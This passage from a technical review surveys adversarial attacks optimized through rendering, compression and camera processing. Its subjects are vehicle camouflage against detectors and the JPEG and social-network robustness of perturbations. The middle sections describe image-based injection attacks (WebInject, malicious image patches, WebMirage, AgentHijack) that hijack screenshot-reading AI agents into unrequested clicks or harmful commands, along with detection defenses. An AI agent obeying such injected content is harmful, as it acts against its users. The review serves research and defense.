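| ACTIVE | Learned network | 1.3% | 7.3% |

FCA's pattern lost most of its effect because reflections on the simulated metal hid it. DTA's score rose by 25 points, which Suryanto and colleagues attribute to inaccurate texture mapping. DTA repeats a small square pattern across the car and positions it by shifting, scaling and rotating a flat image, so the pattern fits poorly on curved bodywork.

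All four attacks got weaker outside their own renderers, as one would expect when an attacker uses a stand-in for the renderer on both the forward and backward passes. BPDA would expose a pattern that worked only in the stand-in, but it would require rendering new pictures in Unreal Engine throughout the optimization.

ACTIVE kept a simplified version of DTA's network but changed other parts of the attack. It projects the pattern onto the car from three directions, using the shape of the surface, so the same pattern can go on different vehicles. It also randomly varies the size, brightness and contrast of each picture during optimization. With DTA's original loss, AP was 60% with neither change, 48% with either one alone and 25% with both. The random variation requires no knowledge of the car or the scene, yet it helped as much as the better projection. It probably stops the pattern from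 depending on fine details that the network gets wrong.

In the four-detector comparison that included CAMOU, average AP was 35% for ACTIVE and 45% for DTA. When trained on only nine colors, the network reproduced 50 others about as accurately as the original version did, using 82% less data.

### Leaving only light and weather to the network

Zhou, Lyu and colleagues (2024) combined the two approaches in *RAUCA*. They argued that DTA and ACTIVE can't guarantee that a pattern lands on the car the same way in optimization and testing, while DAS and FCA leave out the effects of light and weather. In RAUCA, the mesh renderer handles the car's shape and the placement of the pattern, and a network adds environmental effects. The formula is the same as before, except that $\eta_t$ is now the mesh renderer's image of the car.

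The researchers also ran the attack without the network to isolate its contribution. They used training pictures from one kind of weather and from 16, which combined four sun heights with four fog densities. The numbers are AP for YOLOv3 in CARLA.

| Training pictures | Mesh renderer alone | Mesh renderer plus network |
|---|---|---|
| One kind of weather | 60% | 42% |
| 16 kinds of weather | 64% | 30% |

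The network made the attack much stronger in both cases. Without the network, more varied weather made the attack slightly weaker, perhaps because the mesh renderer didn't apply the background's fog or darkness to the car. This comparison is better evidence for learned surrogates than the comparisons between whole attacks, which differ in many other ways.

RAUCA also outperformed rival attacks. Across the 16 weather conditions, it lowered YOLOv3's AP from 70% to 30%, while ACTIVE lowered it to 44% and DTA to 51%. The comparison was uneven, because RAUCA's pattern had been optimized for these conditions and this car, whereas the other two were the patterns their creators had published. On 16 new weather conditions, RAUCA's lead over ACTIVE grew to 22 points. With YOLOX, a detector that none of the patterns targeted, the lead was 1.4 points in the original conditions and 3.5 in the new ones.

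The mesh renderer could pass gradients back only to an intermediate version of the texture, which the attacker then had to convert into a printable pattern with non-differentiable steps. In an extended version of the work, *Toward Robust and Accurate Adversarial Camouflage Generation against Vehicle Detectors*, Zhou, Lyu and colleagues (2024) passed gradients all the way back to the printable pattern. At first, many points on the pattern still received no gradient and stayed as random noise, so the researchers changed how the renderer sampled it. They also cut the network's training time, from 120 minutes to 9 for each pass through the data, which matters because the network must be trained for each new vehicle.

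Gradients can also pass back through the paint pattern to the model that generates it. *CNCA* (Lyu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) used a differentiable renderer and a lighting network, but drew the pattern with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, guided by a text description. The attack adjusts an extra input to the generator instead of the pattern's pixels, within a limit that keeps the result natural-looking. Its average AP across six detectors was 49.5%, about the same as ACTIVE's 50.4% in the same test. A random pattern scored 67.8%.

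### Learning the scene from photographs

The networks in DTA, ACTIVE and RAUCA imitate CARLA, so they inherit its errors. More recent attacks build the surrogate from photographs of the object itself. They use 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many soft, colored blobs and adjusts their positions, shapes and colors until the rendered views match the photographs. The rendering is differentiable, so an attacker can optimize the blobs' colors against a detector.

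*3D Gaussian Splatting Driven Multi-View Robust Physical Adversarial Camouflage Generation* (Lou, Jia and colleagues, 2025) presented the first attack of this kind. Standard splatting captures reflections by letting a blob's color depend on the viewing angle. The attack's optimization could therefore give the same panel different colors from different sides, which is a flaw because ordinary paint can't do this.

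In *R-PGA*, Lou, Liang and colleagues (2026) fixed this by separating the surface's color from the light that falls on it, and optimizing only the color. They also made the attack spend more time on the camera positions and lighting where it kept failing. Different attacks tend to fail at similar angles, and a pattern optimized for the average scene can still fail there. In *Gradient-Reweighted Adversarial Camouflage for Physical Object Detection Evasion*, Liang, Liang and colleagues (2025) had found a related problem, that gradients from different angles conflict.

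In simulation, R-PGA lowered average AP across six detectors from 61% to 7%. The best earlier attack, the extended version of RAUCA, lowered it to 13%. For a fair comparison, Lou and colleagues built the scene for this test from pictures made in the CARLA simulator, so the result doesn't show how much real photographs help. The full method also uses CARLA pictures to train the network that adjusts the background to new lighting.

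Attackers can also target splatted scenes that a robot or vehicle relies on. *3D Gaussian Splat Vulnerabilities* (2025) describes a scene containing a car that looks like road from above. YOLOv8 detected the car in 80 of 110 ordinary views but missed it in 78 of 80 overhead ones. In *ComplicitSplat*, Hull, Yang and colleagues (2025) hid patterns in scenes in a similar way, without access to the detector or the scenes' training images. These attacks tamper with the scene model that a system uses, so they don't need a stand-in for a renderer.

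### What scale models can show about real roads

Five of the teams tested their patterns on model cars. The table shows AP for the detector each pattern targeted.

| Attack | Scale | Detector | Normal car | Camouflaged car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTA | 1:10 | EfficientDet-D0 | 94% | 34% |
| ACTIVE | 1:10 | YOLOv3 | 91% | 9% |
| RAUCA | 1:12 | YOLOv3 | 77% | 20% |
| CNCA | 1:12 | YOLOv3 | 71% | 36% |
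| R-PGA | 1:24 | YOLOv3 | 91% | 28% |

These tests show that patterns optimized through a stand-in can still work when printed and viewed by a real camera in real light. Other detectors were often harder to fool. For example, YOLOv7 scored 49% on ACTIVE's car, and YOLOv4 scored 61% on DTA's.

The published results for these models don't include a car with a random pattern, so it's unclear how much of the fall comes from the optimization. Much of it might not, because in DTA's main simulated test, a random pattern accounted for 36 of the 64 points by which EfficientDet-D0's score fell.

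The results also depend heavily on the setup. When Zhou and colleagues put DTA's pattern on a 1:12 car, YOLOv3's AP fell from 77% to 34%. When Lou and colleagues tested DTA on a 1:24 car, AP fell only from 91% to 83%. Lighting can matter just as much. Under another attack in Lou and colleagues' test, AP was 23% in normal light and 82% in low light. The ranking of the attacks can also change. RAUCA beat DTA and ACTIVE overall in its own physical test, but both did slightly better in fog from a smoke machine. Lou and colleagues report a 6-point lead over the extended RAUCA, which left AP at 35%, but ACTIVE left it at 33% in the same test, so their lead over ACTIVE is about 4 points.

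These models differ from a full-size car on a road in ways that none of the tests covered. Lou and colleagues photographed their toy from 20 to 50 centimeters away, equivalent to about 5 to 12 meters at full size. At highway speed, a driver or an automated system needs to detect a car from much farther away. Zhou and colleagues' extended version changed the simulated surface from car paint to sticker material, which made the simulation more like the stickered models but not more like a painted car. The researchers also scored one detector on separate images. A driving system receives many images of an approaching car and may also have radar or lidar (which measures distance with lasers), so we can't infer from a low AP whether the system would fail to brake.

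Most of these patterns targeted YOLOv3, a 2018 detector. Lou and colleagues also tested theirs in simulation on GLIP and DINO, two detectors they class as foundation models. AP fell from 94% to 67% for GLIP and from 90% to 74% for DINO, whereas it fell from 53% to 2% for YOLOv3.

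## Can an attack be optimized through the rendering of a web page?

A screenshot-based web agent works from a picture of the page, so an attacker who subtly changes that picture may be able to make the agent click on something the user never asked for. But the attacker usually controls only the page, or one image on it, and the software that converts the page into a picture can spoil a carefully computed change. For their WebInject attack, first posted as EnvInjection, Wang and colleagues trained neural networks to imitate the part of this conversion that depends on the user's monitor. The attack worked in about 97% of attempts. Other teams have since attacked similar agents without training a network for this purpose, so it is unclear how much the networks contributed.

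### How a page becomes a screenshot

Color conversion happens after the browser draws the page and before the agent resizes the screenshot. Monitors produce different colors from the same red, green and blue values, so the conversion uses a color profile, a file that describes how a particular monitor behaves. According to Wang and colleagues, a screenshot records the converted values, so the same page gives slightly different screenshots on different monitors.

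A common type of profile defines a short calculation for each pixel:

$$y = c_d^{-1}\left(A_d\, c(x)\right)$$

Here $x$ holds a pixel's three values on the page, and $y$ holds its values in the screenshot. The curve $c$ turns pixel values into amounts of light, the 3-by-3 matrix $A_d$ mixes those amounts to suit monitor $d$, and $c_d^{-1}$ turns the result back into pixel values, which the software rounds to whole numbers. Other profiles contain a table of colors, and the software interpolates between its entries. Either way, a pixel's converted color depends only on its original color, not on neighboring pixels.

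### The WebInject experiments

WebInject's attacker has the model's weights, runs the website or can alter its code, and wants the agent to take a particular action, such as clicking at certain coordinates. To keep the change hard to notice, no pixel value may move by more than 16 levels out of 255. The attack looks for a change $\delta$ that makes the target action $a^*$ as likely as possible, roughly as follows:

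$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{d,p,H}\left[-\log P\left(a^{*} \mid p,\ r(N_d(I_d+\delta)),\ H\right)\right]$$

$I_d$ is the page as the browser draws it for monitor $d$, $N_d$ is the network that imitates this monitor's color conversion, and $r$ is the resizing. The model also receives the user's request $p$ and a list $H$ of earlier actions, which the attacker can't see. Averaging over these makes a single change more likely to work in different situations.

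The researchers trained a separate network for each monitor on images of pages before and after the color conversion. The networks replaced the conversion on both the forward and backward passes, so the method isn't BPDA. The tests used the real conversion, and the high success rates suggest that the networks were accurate enough.

The targets were 212 real web pages and 500 synthetic ones written by GPT-4-Turbo. The real and synthetic pages each covered five categories, including shopping and health care, which made ten datasets. GPT-4-Turbo also wrote ten possible user requests for each page. Wang and colleagues attacked agents built on five open models and compared WebInject with two other kinds of attack. One showed the agent a pop-up containing written instructions. The other computed a change on the screenshot, ignoring the color conversion, and added the same change to the page. The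 table gives attack success rates from the EnvInjection version of the paper, averaged over the ten datasets.

| Model | Best pop-up | Change computed on the screenshot | WebInject |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS | 14.7% | 0.0% | 97.5% |
| Phi-4 | 9.5% | 0.0% | 96.3% |
| Llama 3.2 | 34.5% | 0.0% | 97.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 10.0% | 0.0% | 97.0% |
| Gemma 3 | 6.2% | 0.0% | 97.2% |

WebInject succeeded 98% to 100% of the time on the synthetic datasets and 93% to 98% on the real ones. Rewording the user's request without changing its meaning gave success rates of 87% to 96%. The pop-ups in the comparison used fixed wording, so the results don't cover pop-up attackers who search for more effective text.

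These rates come from tests under conditions that favored the attacker. Each change targeted one page, one request and one action, so the attacker had to anticipate roughly what the user would ask. The lists of earlier actions were random sequences of three to five steps, because real ones are hard to collect. An attack counted as a success if the model wrote the exact target action, whether or not a browser could have carried it out. Wang and colleagues didn't test closed models, citing limited computing power. They also acknowledge that an attacker may be unable to alter the code of a highly trusted site such as Amazon.

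The evidence about monitors is even narrower, because the main results assume a single 27-inch LG monitor. In a further test with up to five monitors, two of them simulated, success fell slightly as the number of monitors grew. The researchers trained the networks on the same pages they attacked, so the results don't show how well the networks would handle new pages. This matters less than it would for a 3D renderer, because a color conversion treats every pixel the same way and a varied set of pages already contains most of the colors a new page would use.

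### Did the color conversion need a network?

An attacker who has the monitor's profile probably doesn't need a learned surrogate. Before the final rounding, the conversion has a useful slope at almost every color, and rounding moves a value by at most half a level, which is small compared with a change of up to 16 levels. As with the game engine in the car experiments, much of the difficulty is that ordinary software returns a picture without derivatives. Wang and colleagues simulated two of their monitors by applying publicly available profiles in software, so the networks for those monitors imitated a calculation the researchers could already run.

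Many Apple screens use a color space called Display P3, which covers more colors than sRGB, the web's usual standard. Converting pure red from sRGB to Display P3 changes its values from (255, 0, 0) to about (234, 51, 35), a bigger shift than WebInject's limit allows. But the attack depends on how the conversion affects the change the attacker adds. If an attacker raises the red value of a mid-gray pixel by 16, from (128, 128, 128) to (144, 128, 128), the pixel in the screenshot goes from (128, 128, 128) to about (141, 129, 128). Most of the change survives, so treating the conversion as the identity would give a reasonable approximation of its slope at this color.

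This makes it harder to explain why the attack that ignored the conversion never worked. In effect, it used the identity on both passes, as if a change to the page would make the same change to the screenshot, with no check against the real conversion. The EnvInjection version doesn't compare the networks with a hand-written formula or with BPDA using the identity, so we can't tell whether the attack needed a network or only had to account for the conversion somehow.

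The zeros may also be due more to the fragility of such changes than to color. *AgentHijack* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trained image patches on screenshots of two web pages and then put the patches on live copies of those pages. It didn't model color conversion, yet some of the patches still made agents run harmful commands. The patches could change pixel values by up to 32 levels, twice WebInject's limit, and were fitted to several screenshots and prompts at once, but they were still sensitive to position. In one test, a patch produced the target text in 11 of 12 attempts at its original position and in none of 96 attempts at eight nearby positions. A change fitted to a single exact image could easily fail after a mild color conversion.

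A learned network has the practical advantage of needing only examples of the conversion. An attacker could use one for a monitor whose profile is unavailable, or for an undocumented chain of display software.

### Attacks through a screen parser

*MIP against Agent* (Aichberger, Paren and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on agents that control a Windows computer. The attacker controls one image, called a "malicious image patch" (MIP), such as a desktop background or a picture in a social media post. It takes up about a seventh of the screen. The researchers handled three obstacles between this image and the model without using a learned surrogate.

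The first was the screen parser, a program that finds buttons, text and pictures, draws numbered boxes around them, and gives the model a written list. It isn't differentiable. Aichberger and colleagues ran the parser $g$ on the original screenshot $s$, kept its output fixed, and required that the patch not alter it:

$$g(s + \delta) = g(s)$$

The researchers chose an area that none of the parser's boxes crossed and checked regularly that the parser hadn't put one there. It never did, probably because the changes were so small. The method works because the screenshot reaches the model both directly and through the parser. Holding the parser's output constant removes the parser from the gradient calculation, but the attacker can still compute gradients along the direct route.

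The researchers used a differentiable approximation of the resizing step. They also rounded the patch to whole pixel values after each PGD step so that it would remain intact when saved as an ordinary image.

A patch fitted to one request and one screen always worked on that pair. With new requests, it worked between 31% and 100% of the time, depending on the setting, the target behavior and how randomly the model chose its words. It never worked on new screens. Fitting a patch to 12 requests and 12 screens raised success on new combinations to between 75% and 100%. These patches, optimized with only one parser, also worked 24% to 98% of the time with a different one.

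Changing the model was a bigger obstacle. A patch fitted to three Llama models worked on those models at least 90% of the time but failed on a fourth model from the same family. The attacker in Aichberger and colleagues' work therefore needs to know which model the agent uses, as in WebInject.

### Pages that change between visits

On a shopping or social media site, the attacker is more likely to be an ordinary user who uploads a picture. The site decides where the picture appears and what surrounds it, and both can change with every visit. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Environmental Injection Attacks against GUI Agents in Realistic Dynamic Environments*, argue that control over the whole page, as in WebInject, is often unrealistic. When they varied the layout and content, earlier image attacks, including malicious image patches, had success rates near zero.

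The Chameleon attack uses a language model to generate many versions of a site and optimizes the image across all of them. This is the same idea as averaging over camera angles and lighting when designing camouflage for a car. Chameleon also adds a loss term meant to increase the attacked model's attention to the attacker's image. On four agents and six simulated websites, it did much better than the earlier attacks.

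Chameleon did less well in a later test by Han, Li and colleagues (2026). In *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution*, they counted an attack as successful only if the browser carried out the intended action. Many agents number the items on a page and ask the model to choose a number. The attacker's picture might be item 7 on one visit and item 12 on the next, so an attack that always aims for "7" can select the wrong item. Neither Chameleon nor an earlier image attack had an average success rate above 17.4%.

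Han and colleagues' attack, WebMirage, had an average success rate of 91.9% over 2,250 tasks on 13 public websites and a test site. It rearranges the page during optimization and updates the target number each time. They also analyzed the agents' code to find which part of the model's answer determines the click. The attacker controlled only one image but needed the agent's code and model weights to design it. The attack also worked on some models not used in the optimization.

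As in the car camouflage studies, each team found that earlier attacks did poorly in its own test, so the exact rankings are somewhat uncertain. Still, WebMirage's result shows that an attack can do well on changing pages when its design accounts for the steps before and after the model.

### From a model's answer to a real action

After the model answers, the agent's software has to recognize a valid action in the text and carry it out. Liu and colleagues measured how often attacks still succeed after these steps. They ran 600 cases on five agents, in which a patch was meant to make the agent open a terminal and enter a harmful command during a harmless task. The target text appeared in 84.5% of cases, the software recognized the target action in 47.0%, and the computer ended up in the state the attacker wanted in 20.3%.

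The software that reads the model's answers accounts for only part of the drop from 84.5% to 47.0%. The paper describes the first figure as coming from an offline test, while the second comes from agents visiting live pages. Liu and colleagues blame some of the losses on page rendering, cropping, compression and small layout changes. The study doesn't separate these causes, so it can't show how much a better model of the rendering would have helped.

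In Liu and colleagues' tests, one agent, based on UI-TARS-1.5, produced the target text every time but never completed the attack. WebInject's figure of 97.5% against an earlier UI-TARS model measures the model's output, so the rate of completed attacks could be lower. The gap between the two rates would probably be smaller than in Liu and colleagues' tests, because WebInject's usual target was a single click in the format the agent expected.

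### Detecting altered screenshots

Aichberger and colleagues suggest having a separate program check each planned action against the user's request, without looking at the screen. They also suggest blurring, cropping or recompressing screenshots, but warn that this could make agents less accurate. They didn't test these defenses.

*SnapGuard* instead tries to detect an attack before the agent acts. It measures how much the contrast between neighboring pixels varies across the screenshot, on the theory that malicious content makes a page unusually uniform. It also extracts text, including faint text on near-white backgrounds, and looks for phrases that could direct an agent, such as requests for a password. Across eight kinds of attack, it caught an average of 66%, compared with 55% for a detector that used GPT-4o to examine the image. It took 1.8 seconds per image, compared with 14.5 for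 GPT-4o.

*SnapGuard* was weaker against attacks that alter pixels. It caught 53% of WebInject samples, while the GPT-4o detector caught none. A simple classifier trained on image features caught 71%, but it raised false alarms on 30% of harmless screenshots, compared with 14% for *SnapGuard*. *SnapGuard* flagged only 13% of samples from another attack that alters screenshots, about the same as its rate on harmless ones.

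Even a 14% false alarm rate would be a serious problem in everyday use. If one screenshot in 1,000 contained a WebInject attack, *SnapGuard* would raise roughly 260 false alarms for every attack it caught.

*SnapGuard* tests its detector with random noise and with different text-reading programs, but leaves adaptive attacks to future work. Its detection rates therefore apply to attackers who don't know about the detector. Han and colleagues tested adaptive defenses against WebMirage and found that the defenses reduced the attack's success only when they also made the agent much worse at its normal tasks.

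## Do attacks survive compression and camera processing?

Most pictures go through compression, camera processing or both before they reach a model. These steps can disable an attack designed without accounting for them. Attacks optimized through an imitation of the step survive much more often, but many work for only one compression level, platform or camera chip.

Web agents can face this problem too, because sites often recompress the pictures that users upload. In *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration*, Seip and Hein (2026) altered one product picture so that a shopping agent would pick that product out of a grid of five. In a mock shop, agents picked it 83.7% of the time on average, compared with about 20% for the unaltered picture. With JPEG compression, the success rate was 22.6%. When they optimized the picture through a differentiable version of JPEG, it succeeded 41.3%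 of the time under real compression.

### What JPEG discards

JPEG compresses a picture in five steps:

1. It converts red, green and blue values into one brightness channel and two color channels.
2. It halves the resolution of the color channels, because people see fine detail less well in color.
3. It divides each channel into blocks of 8 by 8 values.
4. It rewrites each block as a mixture of 64 wave patterns, from broad to fine, and records how much of each pattern the block contains. This is the discrete cosine transform, and the 64 amounts are its coefficients.
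5. It divides each coefficient by a step size and rounds the result to a whole number.

Software then packs the whole numbers into a file without further loss. To display the picture, it multiplies each number by its step size and reverses the other steps. A coefficient $C$ with step size $Q$ therefore comes back as

$$C' = Q \cdot \mathrm{round}(C/Q)$$

The step sizes are generally larger for finer patterns, which people notice less. A lower quality setting scales them all up. At quality 50, the brightness step is 16 for a block's average and 99 for its finest pattern.

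Suppose an attacker adds a checkerboard to a flat gray block, with pixels alternately 3 levels brighter and 3 levels darker. The coefficient for the finest pattern rises from 0 to about 20, which rounds to 0 because its step is 99. The checkerboard's other coefficients are even smaller relative to their steps, so the whole pattern disappears. If the attacker instead brightens every pixel by 3 levels, the coefficient for the average rises by 24, or one and a half steps, and the change survives as a shift of 2 or 4 levels.

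Rounding also removes the gradient, because its slope is zero almost everywhere. All the image data passes through rounded coefficients, so no gradient gets back to the pixels. The other steps are weighted sums with simple derivatives, so an attacker only has to replace the rounding.

### Writing a differentiable JPEG by hand

Shin and Song, in *JPEG-resistant Adversarial Images* (2017), replaced rounding with

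$$\mathrm{round}(x) + (x - \mathrm{round}(x))^3$$

This approximation differs from true rounding by at most 0.125. Its slope is $3(x - \mathrm{round}(x))^2$, which is 0 at whole numbers and rises to 0.75 halfway between them. The gradient is therefore largest for coefficients that are close to rounding to a different whole number. It almost vanishes for fine-detail coefficients near zero, where rounding would erase a small change anyway.

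Shin and Song tested attacks on 1,000 photographs, using a real JPEG encoder. Each attack could change each pixel value by up to 7 levels out of 255, and succeeded only if the classifier gave one particular wrong label out of 1,000 possible labels. The columns below show the compression applied to each photograph before classification.

| Attack optimized for | No JPEG | Quality 75 | Quality 50 | Quality 25 |
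|---|---|---|---|---|
| No JPEG | 99.2% | 9.6% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| Quality 25 | 1.3% | 3.3% | 14.2% | 64.5% |
| All four settings | 97.2% | 90.5% | 84.2% | 69.1% |

The differentiable version raised success at quality 25 from almost zero to 64.5%, but the resulting images rarely worked at other settings or without compression. Optimizing for all four settings at once largely solved this. The attack gave more weight to the settings where it performed worst. This is a variation on the method of averaging over camera angles used for a painted car.

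Shin and Song used their approximation on both the forward and backward passes, as Sitawarin and colleagues later did for JPEG and reduced color precision. Using the approximation on both passes is less risky here than with learned surrogates for a renderer, because the error in each coefficient is at most an eighth of a rounding step.

*MetaCloak-JPEG*, a tool that protects personal photographs against deepfakes, instead uses the straight-through estimator, which sets the slope of rounding to 1 on the backward pass. Dividing and multiplying by the step size then cancel out, as do the cosine transform and its inverse, so the gradient passes back through JPEG unchanged except for the averaging of colors. *MetaCloak-JPEG* (2026) describes the estimator as a way to move the perturbation into the broader patterns that compression preserves, but any preference for those patterns must come from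 the forward pass, where changes that round away have no effect on the model.

Another option is to approximate rounding with a Fourier series, a sum of waves that gets closer to rounding's staircase shape as it gains terms. *Invertible Image Signal Processing* (2021) did this to train a network that recovers a camera's raw data from a JPEG. However, adding terms doesn't make the slopes more accurate. At whole numbers, the true slope is 0, but the slope of the series is 1 with an even number of terms and −1 with an odd number.

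An attacker can also try to avoid fine detail without imitating JPEG, which doesn't require knowing the quality setting. *Improving the JPEG-resistance of Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition by Interpolation Smoothing* (2024) takes this approach.

### Imitating a social network

A photo-sharing platform does more to a picture than compress it. *Neural Imaging Pipelines* (2019), a study of how to detect manipulated photographs, modeled such a service as shrinking a picture by half and then applying JPEG compression. Facebook also adjusts each picture with a filter whose details are unknown, and chooses the JPEG quality separately for each one. An outsider doesn't know the exact operations, but can upload pictures, download the results and train a network on the pairs to imitate them.

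Wang, Guo and colleagues (2020) wanted to stop neural networks from extracting private information from photographs shared on social networks. In *Towards compression-resistant privacy-preserving photo sharing on social networks*, they noted that the platforms' compression weakens protective perturbations, so they developed ComModel, a network that imitates the compression.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Generating Robust Adversarial Examples against Online Social Networks (OSNs)*, argued that ComModel overlooks everything a platform does besides compression. Their simulated social network passes each image through a trained network that imitates the platform's unknown operations, then through a JPEG layer that uses Shin and Song's rounding. The researchers read the JPEG quality from downloaded files and used the most common value for each platform: 92 for Facebook, 85 for the Chinese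 messaging service QQ and 58 for WeChat. They trained the Facebook version on 3,000 altered pictures and their downloaded copies.

They also required each picture to work whether or not anyone uploaded it. If $f$ is the classifier, $\hat{P}$ the simulated platform and $y$ the correct label, the PGD version of the attack maximizes

$$\lambda\,\mathcal{L}(f(x'), y) + (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}(f(\hat{P}(x')), y)$$

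where $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two goals.

The table shows how often pictures still fooled a classifier after a real upload and download. The underlying Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that fools the classifier, so the altered pictures end up just past its decision boundary, and slight processing can push them back across.

| Stand-in used by the attack | Facebook, VGG-19 | Facebook, ResNet-50 | Facebook, Inception-V3 | WeChat, VGG-19 | QQ, VGG-19 |
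|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0% | 19.0% | 26.5% | 22.0% | 20.0% |
| ComModel | 21.5% | 30.5% | 39.5% | 48.0% | 54.0% |
| Shin and Song's JPEG | 65.0% | 64.0% | 79.0% | 47.0% | 43.0% |
| Simulated social network | 70.0% | 70.5% | 88.0% | 65.0% | 60.0% |

The simulated network's largest gain over an attack that ignored the platform was 61.5 percentage points, on Inception-V3. Its gain over Shin and Song's JPEG method alone was only 5 to 9 points on Facebook. The Facebook test used 200 pictures, so a 5-point lead amounts to 10 pictures. The WeChat test used 100 pictures and the QQ test used 50.

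The simulated network had a clearer advantage over the older methods before the pictures were uploaded. Its pictures fooled the classifier every time, compared with 27% to 79% of the time for ComModel and 14.5% to 60% for JPEG alone in these tests. The other two methods aimed only to fool the classifier after compression, so the difference probably comes more from aiming to fool it both before and after compression than from imitating the platform better.

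The size of the gain also depends on the underlying attack. On VGG-19, the surrogate raised PGD's success rate after pictures passed through Facebook from 45% to 93%. With a version that adds momentum, where each step carries over part of the previous ones, the surrogate raised the rate from 77.5% to 94.5%.

Liu and colleagues tested the parts of their simulator on ResNet-50, keeping the two-part goal. With the trained network alone, 45% of pictures survived Facebook's processing, compared with 19% for the original attack. The network did not reproduce JPEG's block patterns well. Adding a hand-written layer for JPEG, a known step in the processing, raised survival to 70.5%, a gain about as large as the network's.

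In those tests, surrogates that imitated the processing more accurately generally produced more successful attacks, but ComModel was an exception. It reproduced Facebook's changes more accurately than Shin and Song's JPEG did, with a mean squared error of 8.3 compared with 9.9. Yet attacks through ComModel were far less successful on all three Facebook classifiers in the table. As with the rippled surrogate earlier, the surrogate with more accurate outputs did not have more useful gradients.

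A stand-in that imitates one platform well can also work poorly for another. PGD pictures optimized for Facebook survived it 93% of the time, but only 25% survived WeChat and 26% survived QQ, little better than pictures made without considering any platform. Carlini–Wagner pictures did better on WeChat and QQ, where 37.5% and 46.5% survived, compared with 16.5% and 12% without a stand-in. Differences in compression probably explain part of the drop. At Facebook's usual quality of 92, the step for the finest pattern is about 16, so the checkerboard from the earlier example would mostly survive, but at WeChat's quality of 58, the step is 83 and the checkerboard would vanish.

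### Fooling one camera but not another

With their surrogates for camera chips, Phan and colleagues pursued a harder goal than fooling a classifier. The altered image had to fool the classifier behind one chip and leave the same classifier unaffected behind others. In slightly simplified form, the attack solves

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\ \mathcal{L}\bigl(g(\hat{h}(x+\delta)),\, t\bigr) + \sum_i \mathcal{L}\bigl(g(\hat{h}_i(x+\delta)),\, g(h_i(x))\bigr)$$

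Here $g$ is the classifier, $t$ is the wrong label the attacker wants, $\hat{h}$ approximates the target chip and each $\hat{h}_i$ approximates another chip $h_i$. The first term pushes the classifier toward $t$ on images from the target camera, and the other terms keep its predictions unchanged for the other cameras.

The first surrogates produced pictures that looked like the chips' own, but attacks through them often failed. Phan and colleagues blamed inaccurate gradients, which do the most harm when one perturbation has to meet requirements for several cameras. They then perturbed copies of the images they planned to attack, ran the copies through the real chip and trained the surrogate further on the results. This "local proxy" consistently gave higher success rates. Papernot and colleagues had refined their substitute models in a similar way. Pictures from Phan's original and retrained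 surrogates both looked right, so inspecting them couldn't show which surrogate had usable gradients.

The tests used two chips and two simple software pipelines. The table shows how often an attack produced the chosen label on its target chip, and how often the other three pipelines misclassified the same image.

| Target chip | Goal | Success on target | Misclassified by others |
|---|---|---|---|
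| Movidius Myriad 2 | Fool this chip | 93.5% | 28.4–39.7% |
| Movidius Myriad 2 | Fool only this chip | 92.2% | 0–4.3% |
| ARM Mali C71 | Fool this chip | 94.4% | 14.5–34.3% |
| ARM Mali C71 | Fool only this chip | 93.8% | 0–4.8% |

Designing the attack to leave other cameras unaffected barely reduced its success on the target camera. The effect on other cameras stayed below 8%, even counting images where the prediction stayed the same but its confidence changed noticeably. Attacks designed without this restriction also failed on most other cameras, so a perturbation that works on one camera chip may not work on another.

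The researchers photographed pictures on a monitor, then added the perturbation digitally to the raw image before it reached the chip. The results therefore don't show that someone could fool a camera by altering the scene in front of it. A real attacker would need access to the data between the sensor and the chip. The researchers also gave the surrogate extra training on the images they attacked, so attacking new images would require running the chip again.

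In a second experiment, closer to a physical attack, Phan and colleagues changed the picture on the monitor, so the perturbation passed through a real lens and sensor as well as the chip. The surrogate modeled the whole process from the screen to the finished picture. About 90% of attacks succeeded on the target lens, and fewer than 10% transferred to a camera with a different lens. The camera stood on a tripod facing the monitor, so the experiment avoided the changes in angle and lighting that weakened some of the car patterns.

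### Camera processing as a defense

If camera processing can destroy a perturbation, a system might apply such processing as a defense. In *All You Need is RAW*, Zhang, Dong and Heide (2021) built a defense that uses a trained network to estimate a camera's raw data from each incoming picture. A second network and a conventional software pipeline each convert that estimate back into a color picture, and the defense blends the two results, with 70% of the weight on the network's version.

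The researchers included the conventional pipeline because it is non-differentiable. Both networks are differentiable, so an attacker with their weights could compute gradients through them.

The defense did well against attacks computed on the classifier alone. When PGD could change pixel values by up to 4 levels, ResNet-101 with the defense still classified 66.2% of pictures correctly, compared with 50.1% for the next best of six other defenses and 21.7% for JPEG. But these attacks don't need gradients through the defense, so the tests provide little evidence of whether its non-differentiable part helps.

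BPDA is a more relevant test. Accuracy under it was 38.9% for the new defense, at most 6.4% for the other six, and 0.08% for JPEG. However, the 38.9% is for a version of the defense that Zhang and colleagues had to modify for this test. The main experiments also don't include an attack that uses a surrogate trained on the conventional pipeline. Phan and colleagues, whose team also included Heide, had already obtained usable gradients that way for chips whose workings they didn't know.

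### Photographs that people protect themselves

Some people add perturbations to their photographs before posting them, so that face-recognition systems can't identify them or image generators can't learn their faces. Like an attacker's perturbations, these have to survive any processing applied before the image reaches the model. According to *MetaCloak-JPEG*, perturbations from earlier anti-deepfake tools can lose up to 80% of their protective signal when someone uploads the picture.

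Besides compression, attacks on face recognition may have to survive alignment, in which deployed systems find landmarks such as the eyes and mouth, then rotate, scale and crop the picture so that every face has the same position and size. In *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026) found that most tests of face-privacy tools use the wrong input, because they shrink the whole photograph, or a box around the face, to the size the recognizer expects instead of aligning the face. The researchers could confirm alignment in the evaluation of only one of the 13 methods they examined, TIP-IM, from 2021.

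They scored the same 1,000 protected photographs both ways. Protection counts as successful if the recognizer fails to match a protected photograph with its original.

| Protection | Whole photograph | Aligned face | Aligned face, after optimizing through alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard momentum attack | 54.8% | 24.4% | 74.6% |
| Attack that concentrates changes where they help most | 92.9% | 86.0% | 98.2% |

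The standard attack lost more than half of its measured protection, a drop of roughly 31 points. Cropping the edges of the photograph accounted for less than 5 of those points. The change in resampling, which is how software calculates the smaller picture's pixels from the larger one's, accounted for almost 27.

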